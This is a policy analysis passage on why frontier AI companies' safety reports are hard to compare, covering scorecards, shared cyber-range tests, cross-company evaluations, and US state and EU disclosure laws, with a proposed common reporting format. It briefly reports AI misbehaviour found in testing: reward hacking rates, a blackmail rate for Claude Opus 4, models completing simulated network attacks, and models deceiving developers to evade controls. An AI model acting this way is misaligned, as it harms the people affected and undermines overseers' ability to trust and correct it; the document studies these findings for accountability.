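The scorecards cover disclosure, written policy and safety in practice, which people often confuse. A company can disclose a lot about a dangerous model, write a strict policy that it doesn't follow, or run a safe product and say little about it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Their method could not penalise this because they scored only the text of frameworks. It also could not detect a threshold that a company had set too high to be useful.

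Readers may learn little about catastrophic risk from a transparency score, as IBM's 95 points show. IBM earned them with Granite 3.3, and it estimated a total cost of $10 million for a Granite 3 model with eight billion parameters. Such disclosure helps customers and researchers, and it undermines other companies' claims that they can't say more. But a model like this raises fewer of the questions about weapons and loss of control that fill a frontier developer's report, and IBM has less to lose by answering them.

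The safety index is meant to cover all three. Its area on current harms includes results from several standard safety tests. Alibaba and the Chinese developer Z.ai each got a C- in that area, ahead of Meta with a D-. In risk assessment, which depends on what companies report about their own testing, Meta got a D+ while Alibaba and Z.ai failed. So a company that documents little can still do better in an area that partly measures how its models behave. The comparison is imperfect because the current harms area also includes privacy, military contracts and incidents such as the children's safety cases against Meta.

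Averaging such different subjects makes the overall grade hard to interpret. When grading information sharing, for example, the Future of Life Institute considers whether a company answered its survey and whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that published excellent safety reports but opposed such a ban would lose credit for its political position in the same category where other companies lose credit for secrecy.

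The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. A developer could therefore raise its grade by exaggerating its testing, at least until a journalist or a former employee exposed it. Detailed checklists such as STREAM make omissions easier to find, but they can't establish that a reported result is true, which requires someone other than the developer to test the model.

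### Running the same test on different models

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI on a cyber range, a simulated network for models to attack. The attack has 32 steps, and a model succeeds only if it completes them all.

| Model | Complete attacks | Plausible range for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
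| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

Models from both companies attempted the same task on the range, so these results can be compared in a way that the companies' own verdicts can't, since Anthropic has no cyber threshold to compare with OpenAI's. All three models could carry out a long attack without help, though none succeeded every time.

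The range is less useful for ranking the models. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals, which are wide because each model had only ten attempts. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview had the same score, but one could easily be several times as reliable as the other. The later version's lead is also uncertain. If two models were equally good and succeeded nine times between them in 20 attempts, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time.

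Still, the later version was probably better, since developers usually improve a model between versions. If so, the difference between two versions of one company's model was larger than the measured difference between the two companies' models. Comparing GPT-5.5 with "Mythos Preview" would lead to a different conclusion depending on which version the tester used.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic found that o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help simulated users with harmful requests. A company has an interest in making its rival look worse, so Anthropic's praise for o3 is more convincing than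 the same praise from OpenAI would be.

OpenAI's results show why even a shared test may not produce a clear winner. On questions designed to draw out false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time and made relatively few errors. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 27 right, while another answers 90 and gets 63 right. The second gives more than twice as many correct answers but makes 27 errors, compared with three for the first. A hospital might prefer the first model, but the second might be more useful where errors matter less.

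The exercise also gave each company a way to find faults that its own tests had missed. But it was a single round between two companies, each using tests it had developed mainly for its own models. OpenAI cautioned that differences in access, and each company's greater familiarity with its own models, made it hard to compare the models fairly.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security flaws, published a broader comparison in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes rates of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. The rates ranged from under 1% to over 60%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large unless there were very few trials. Leading models usually differ much less on tests of knowledge, which suggests that reward hacking depends heavily on how a developer trains its model.

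Like the 84% blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4, these rates apply only to the situations the testers designed. The models' ranking is probably more reliable than the exact percentages, though even the ranking could change if some models are better at finding one kind of loophole.

Gray Swan also works for developers, so it may be testing its own customers. It could have a reason to avoid embarrassing them, or to make the dangers look serious to attract more work. Neither possibility shows that its results are wrong. Readers would have more reason to trust the results if another group could repeat them. That group would need the tasks, the model versions and the scoring rules.

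### What shared tests leave incomparable

Testing models on the same tasks removes one of the main obstacles to comparing developers' reports, but the tester may still get the models in different conditions. One developer may provide a pre-release checkpoint, as OpenAI did when SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, while another may leave the tester to use the public product, which has had more time to improve.

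Comparisons also depend on how much access testers have to each model. Reading the reasoning a model wrote before acting helps testers judge whether it cheated or made a mistake, but developers often give outsiders only a summary of this text or none of it. If a tester can read the full reasoning of model A but only the answers of model B, the tester will find a larger share of A's misconduct. A would then look worse because its developer was more open, which is also a problem with published examples of misbehaviour.

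Testers also have to choose between comparing versions of the models that don't refuse requests and comparing products with all their protections. In their 2025 exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic each relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model, such as filters, but the models could still refuse because of their training. The results therefore don't show the most that the models could do or exactly what the public would encounter.

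Elicitation is the hardest condition to make equal. A tester can give every model the same tools, instructions and computing budget, but those may suit one model better than another. Suppose model A completes an attack in 10% of attempts with a small budget and 50% with a large one, while model B's rates are 20% and 30%. B looks more dangerous with the small budget and A with the large one, even though both models get the same budget in each test.

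One remedy is to report both the result from a standard set-up and the best result anyone has obtained, much as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra. A high score on a programming test helps developers sell their model, but they may not want to help obtain the best result on a test of dangerous abilities, because a high score there could lead to tighter restrictions.

Outside testers may also depend on the companies whose models they test. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had paid some of their outside testers, and that other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing finished only after its own staff had used the model broadly for a period. Testing that finishes then can still inform the public release, but it is too late to prevent harm during the internal use.

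A developer can also refuse outsiders any access to a model that it uses only internally or releases only to a few partners. Shared tests are therefore most likely to leave out the newest and most restricted models, unless their developers agree to take part or a law requires an independent audit.

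## Would legal duties or a common format make reports comparable?

In 2025, three leading developers released models without first publishing a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March without a model card because, it said, the release was experimental. It published a short card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it would not write a system card because the model was not a frontier model. xAI, which had promised in its framework to share test results, released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. Until then, an adviser's statement was almost the only public evidence that xAI had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

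The companies' voluntary commitments left terms such as "experimental" and "frontier" vague, so each company could decide for itself whether it had to publish a report. A law can define when a report is required and what it must contain, but lawmakers have so far done little to specify the contents.

### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. Under the act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a "transparency report" by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

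Under these definitions, Google could not avoid the duty merely by calling a public release experimental, nor could OpenAI by describing its model as behind the frontier. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power it used for GPT-4.1, so outsiders could not have checked whether the model was over the limit.

Much of the report California requires is basic information. Every frontier developer must give its web address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its own framework. A developer can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card. The act sets no minimum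 level of detail for the summaries.

The European Union's rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other suitable means. The Code's safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, requires companies that sign the Code to give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models, a "Safety and Security Model Report" for each model by the time it goes on the market. A company may take up to 15 more business days if it first sends an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

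New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the version she signed in December 2025 was not specific enough. The legislature then rewrote it to match California's law more closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Much of the text in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) is identical to California's. One difference is that New York requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, while California requires only a description of their approach.

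Illinois passed a similar law, Senate Bill 315, in July 2026 and added an annual audit. From January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party each year to check its compliance with the law's safety framework requirements (DLA Piper, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor must be able to see unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. According to *Illinois SB 315* (2026), a summary by the government technology vendor Carahsoft, the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the audit and a redacted version of the auditor's report.

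| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Public | Safety framework, and a report with each release | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, if needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Safety framework, and a report with each release | Safety framework, transparency reports, and audit results with redactions |
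| For officials only | Summaries of the risk from the company's own use of its models, usually every three months | Full Model Report | Summaries of the risk from the company's own use, usually every three months | Regular summaries of the risk from the company's own use |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
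| What the company may remove from public documents | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards | Same as California | Redactions allowed, but not for the auditor |
| Common capability thresholds or tests | None | None | None | None found; the audit covers the law's framework requirements |

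The laws also define incidents differently. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the attack would seem to fall under the EU Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which a company must report within five days. It is less clear whether California's law covers it. Most of the state's categories require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A count of incidents in California could therefore be lower than a European count of the same events. California will also publish its figures without naming companies, so nobody could use them to compare developers.

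### Common duties without common measures

In its findings, the California legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The act makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardise it. It specifies how much harm counts as catastrophic (death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident), but each company still chooses its own capability thresholds and tests. For example, OpenAI can report that a model is High while Anthropic reports that a model has reached CB-1, and both can comply.

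For most serious risks, the EU Code requires a company to set measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not reached, but the company writes the tiers itself. It must also estimate the probability and severity of each risk, in words or numbers. Suppose one company describes a cyberattack as unlikely but high-impact, while another reports a 1–2% chance of €1–5 billion in damage. The second estimate implies expected damage of €10 million to €100 million, but a reader can't tell whether the first company thinks the risk is larger or smaller than that.

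California can also fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, which puts companies that make precise promises at greater risk. If company A promises a trial with volunteers before every release, company B promises "appropriate testing", and neither runs a trial, only A has clearly broken the law. The Illinois audit is similarly limited as a basis for comparison, because two clean audits would show only that each company had kept promises it wrote itself. An auditor with access to internal records might still discover a lapse like the one with Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers.

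New York's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would go further by requiring a state office to adopt minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028. These standards would stop companies from making their promises too weak, but companies that exceeded the minimum could still use different definitions.

The EU Code's requirements for the contents of a Model Report come much closer to a common standard. A signatory must include all the test results relevant to understanding a model's serious risks. For each test, it must explain the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compare the scores with human baselines where possible. It must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, justify its decision to proceed, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. These requirements cover much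 of what Reed and colleagues found missing from three developers' reports in 2025.

The AI Office receives all of this with almost no redactions. The public may receive much less, because a signatory must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce serious risks, and then only with high-level descriptions. A European official could therefore compare two models' biology tests in detail, while a researcher outside government still could not.

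### Have the duties changed what companies publish?

Google's practice has changed since Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 4 Argon had a model card on the day of its general release in October 2026, and a much longer safety report dated the same month. The longer report is titled *Safety & Security Report*, which is close to the name of the EU's Model Report, and covers several of the same subjects, including outside testing. Google probably wrote it with the Code in mind, but the law may not be the only cause of the change, since Google had also faced public criticism over the missing card.

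Argon's release also shows that the timing rules can be unclear. Google gave some cybersecurity partners access about two weeks before the date on the model card. If those partners were using Argon for their own work, California's definition of deployment would appear to cover that access, and Google should have published the required information by the time it began. Google could reply that the partners were mainly evaluating the model, or that it had published the information elsewhere.

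The longer report did not make Argon much easier to compare, and California's law does not prevent the unexplained scores and changing baselines that Zvi criticised.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 for legal compliance, shows more clearly how the laws have affected companies. Its threshold for serious harm closely follows California's definition. OpenAI had dropped harmful manipulation from its Preparedness Framework, but the new document covers it because manipulation is one of the four risks that the EU Code requires every signatory to assess.

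Legal duties have made reports only partly comparable, because OpenAI set no risk tiers for manipulation. This seems to conflict with the Code, which lists manipulation among four risks and lets companies use criteria other than tiers only for risks outside that list. Readers also now have to consult two sets of definitions, because OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework.

No authority appears to have announced a penalty under SB 53 or the EU rules by early December 2026. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex raised the possibility of a case in California, but only the state's attorney general can bring one. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Illinois allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort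 to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These amounts won't worry a company with billions in revenue, though it may worry about a public finding that it misled people. California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. Unlike an outside scorecard, this prohibition gives readers some protection against invented results.

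### The case for a common format

A common format would require every developer to provide the same basic facts in the same place. Readers could then see at once when a company had left something out. Now they have to search hundreds of pages to be confident that a fact is missing, and even then the company may have published it under another heading or in another document.

If each fact were also in a labelled, machine-readable field, researchers could collect the facts automatically and compare many models at once. The gaps in the *Evaluation Cards* database show the need for this. A shared format could also save developers work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer, draws on both the EU Code and California's law, so one document could largely satisfy both.

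Before SB 53 became law, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) made a related argument to the state's governor. It recommended that companies publish information according to clear standards set by policymakers, and that independent parties be able to verify safety claims. The report drew partly on experience with consumer products and energy.

STREAM provides a checklist for biology and chemistry benchmarks but covers the testers in less detail. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a record of who tested a model, what they tested, how they did it and what access they had. The record would also cover how the testers were chosen and paid, and whether anyone reviewed their work. Throughout the record, testers should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Developers could include all this in a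 system card instead of publishing a separate document.

Staufer and colleagues developed the list from 25 earlier papers and used it to score 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025. For each item, a report got two points for comprehensive information, one for minimal information and none for leaving it out. The scores measure how thorough the reporting was, not how good the tests were. For example, a report could earn full marks for review by disclosing that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

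| Item | What a report should explain | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | What could make the findings unreliable or hard to generalise | 1.30 |
| Scope | What the testers examined and for what purpose | 1.25 |
| Method | How they ran the test and interpreted the scores | 1.15 |
| Justifications | Why they chose these methods and measures | 1.10 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how to ask for corrections | 1.10 |
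| Testers | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for the test to reflect the real world | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | Which version they had, with which safeguards, and how much time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the testers were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

The average across all the items was 0.86. Thirteen of the 20 reports had no information on access or resources, and none covered them comprehensively. Seventeen had nothing on how the testers were selected or paid, including all seven reports by outside testers (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute), where readers have the most reason to want that information. Google's four documents averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44 in order of release, so the company evidently could report more than it sometimes did.

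All of these reports came out before the European and Californian duties took effect, and some testers may report more now. Under the EU Code, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and its written reasoning if available. Signatories generally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. If every developer followed these rules, testers running the same test on several models would be more likely to get access to each model under similar conditions.

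A common format could also record how thorough an audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the technology and organisations needed for the third and fourth levels don't exist yet. The paper describes the first level as the best of current practice and recommends the second as a near-term goal for leading developers. If reports stated the level, readers would not confuse a review of a company's written argument, like METR's review of Anthropic's August Risk Report, with an audit that had checked the underlying facts.

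### A small core with free text

A workable format could require a few fields for each important test, and then let the developer write as much ordinary prose as it wanted. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Saved copy from 3 March; public release on 20 March |
| Test | Laboratory troubleshooting, version 2; 150 of 200 questions |
| Set-up | Safeguards off; web search on; one attempt per question |
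| Result | 48%, give or take 8 points; 6 refusals, counted as wrong |
| Comparison | 12 experts, averaging 30% on the same questions |
| Tester | Outside company, chosen and paid by the developer |
| Access | Version without trained refusals for ten days; no written reasoning |
| Result expires if | The developer retrains the model or gives it new tools |
| Withheld | Sample questions, for public safety; the AI Office has them |

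The developer would still need to explain what the entry leaves out, such as why it chose the test, what the score implies about real attackers and why it released the model. But someone comparing two models could see immediately whether their safeguards were on and whether they had the same number of attempts.

One objection is that the science is too young to standardise. Bommasani and colleagues themselves point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, and warn that early policy choices can shape a system for a long time. If a law had made a particular virology test compulsory in 2024, companies might still be reporting scores on it after models had saturated it. The core avoids this mistake because it requires companies to describe the test they used but doesn't prescribe which one to use.

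The fields could still become outdated or unsuitable. "Attempts per question" makes sense for a set of exam questions but not for an expert who spends a week trying to provoke bad behaviour. If regulators gave the most weight to results that fitted the form, companies might run more exam-style tests and fewer open-ended ones. The core should therefore contain only facts that apply to almost any test, with extra fields for particular kinds of test. Regulators should also be able to change the form without a new law. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

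A second worry is that companies will write reports only to satisfy the checklist. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and the same could happen to reporting. A developer could fill in every field truthfully for a test its model was bound to pass, or describe its access arrangements perfectly while giving testers too little time. Free text doesn't solve this, because a company can just as easily write pages of reassuring explanation.

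Random samples would help, since a company can't pick the most flattering ones, but five may be too few. If a model behaves badly in 10% of runs, five random samples have about a 41% chance of including at least one bad run. If it does so in 1% of runs, the chance is about 5%, and 100 samples would raise it to about 63%. The EU Code sensibly lets the AI Office ask for more samples. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures rather than only check the company's. A common format can make weak testing easier to spot, but someone with access and expertise still has to look for it.

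Publishing more detail could also help attackers, though some details are far more dangerous than others. The number of attempts or the name of the company that paid the testers wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, but a sample question about a pathogen or an exact account of how testers got past a safeguard could be dangerous. The developer can withhold such details from the public and give them to a regulator or auditor, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. California already requires companies to describe and justify their redactions as far as they safely can, and to keep the unredacted material for five years. A "withheld" field would put that explanation beside the missing fact.

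The comparison itself is harder to make safe, because a public database of scores from biological weapons tests run with safeguards off would let a potential attacker see which model was most worth stealing or jailbreaking. Regulators could receive exact scores while the public saw only broad ranges, but readers would then lose some of the precision that made a common format attractive. The benefit of publishing exact scores probably outweighs this danger for most tests, but it may not for the few that come closest to measuring help with mass-casualty weapons.

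A standard form would also have no field for some important findings, such as the invented chicken company that early versions of Claude Opus 4 mentioned. Free text handles these well as long as companies keep writing it. SB 53 encourages them to disclose more than the minimum but doesn't require it.

Readers may neglect the text even when companies write it. A score in a database is much easier to find and rank than a warning on page 140, just as the 84% in the blackmail headline was repeated more widely than the conditions behind it. Each result's entry could link to the passage that explains its limitations. Developers could also be required to describe any serious unexpected behaviour in a separate field, in their own words, so that people who read only the core would at least know that it had happened.
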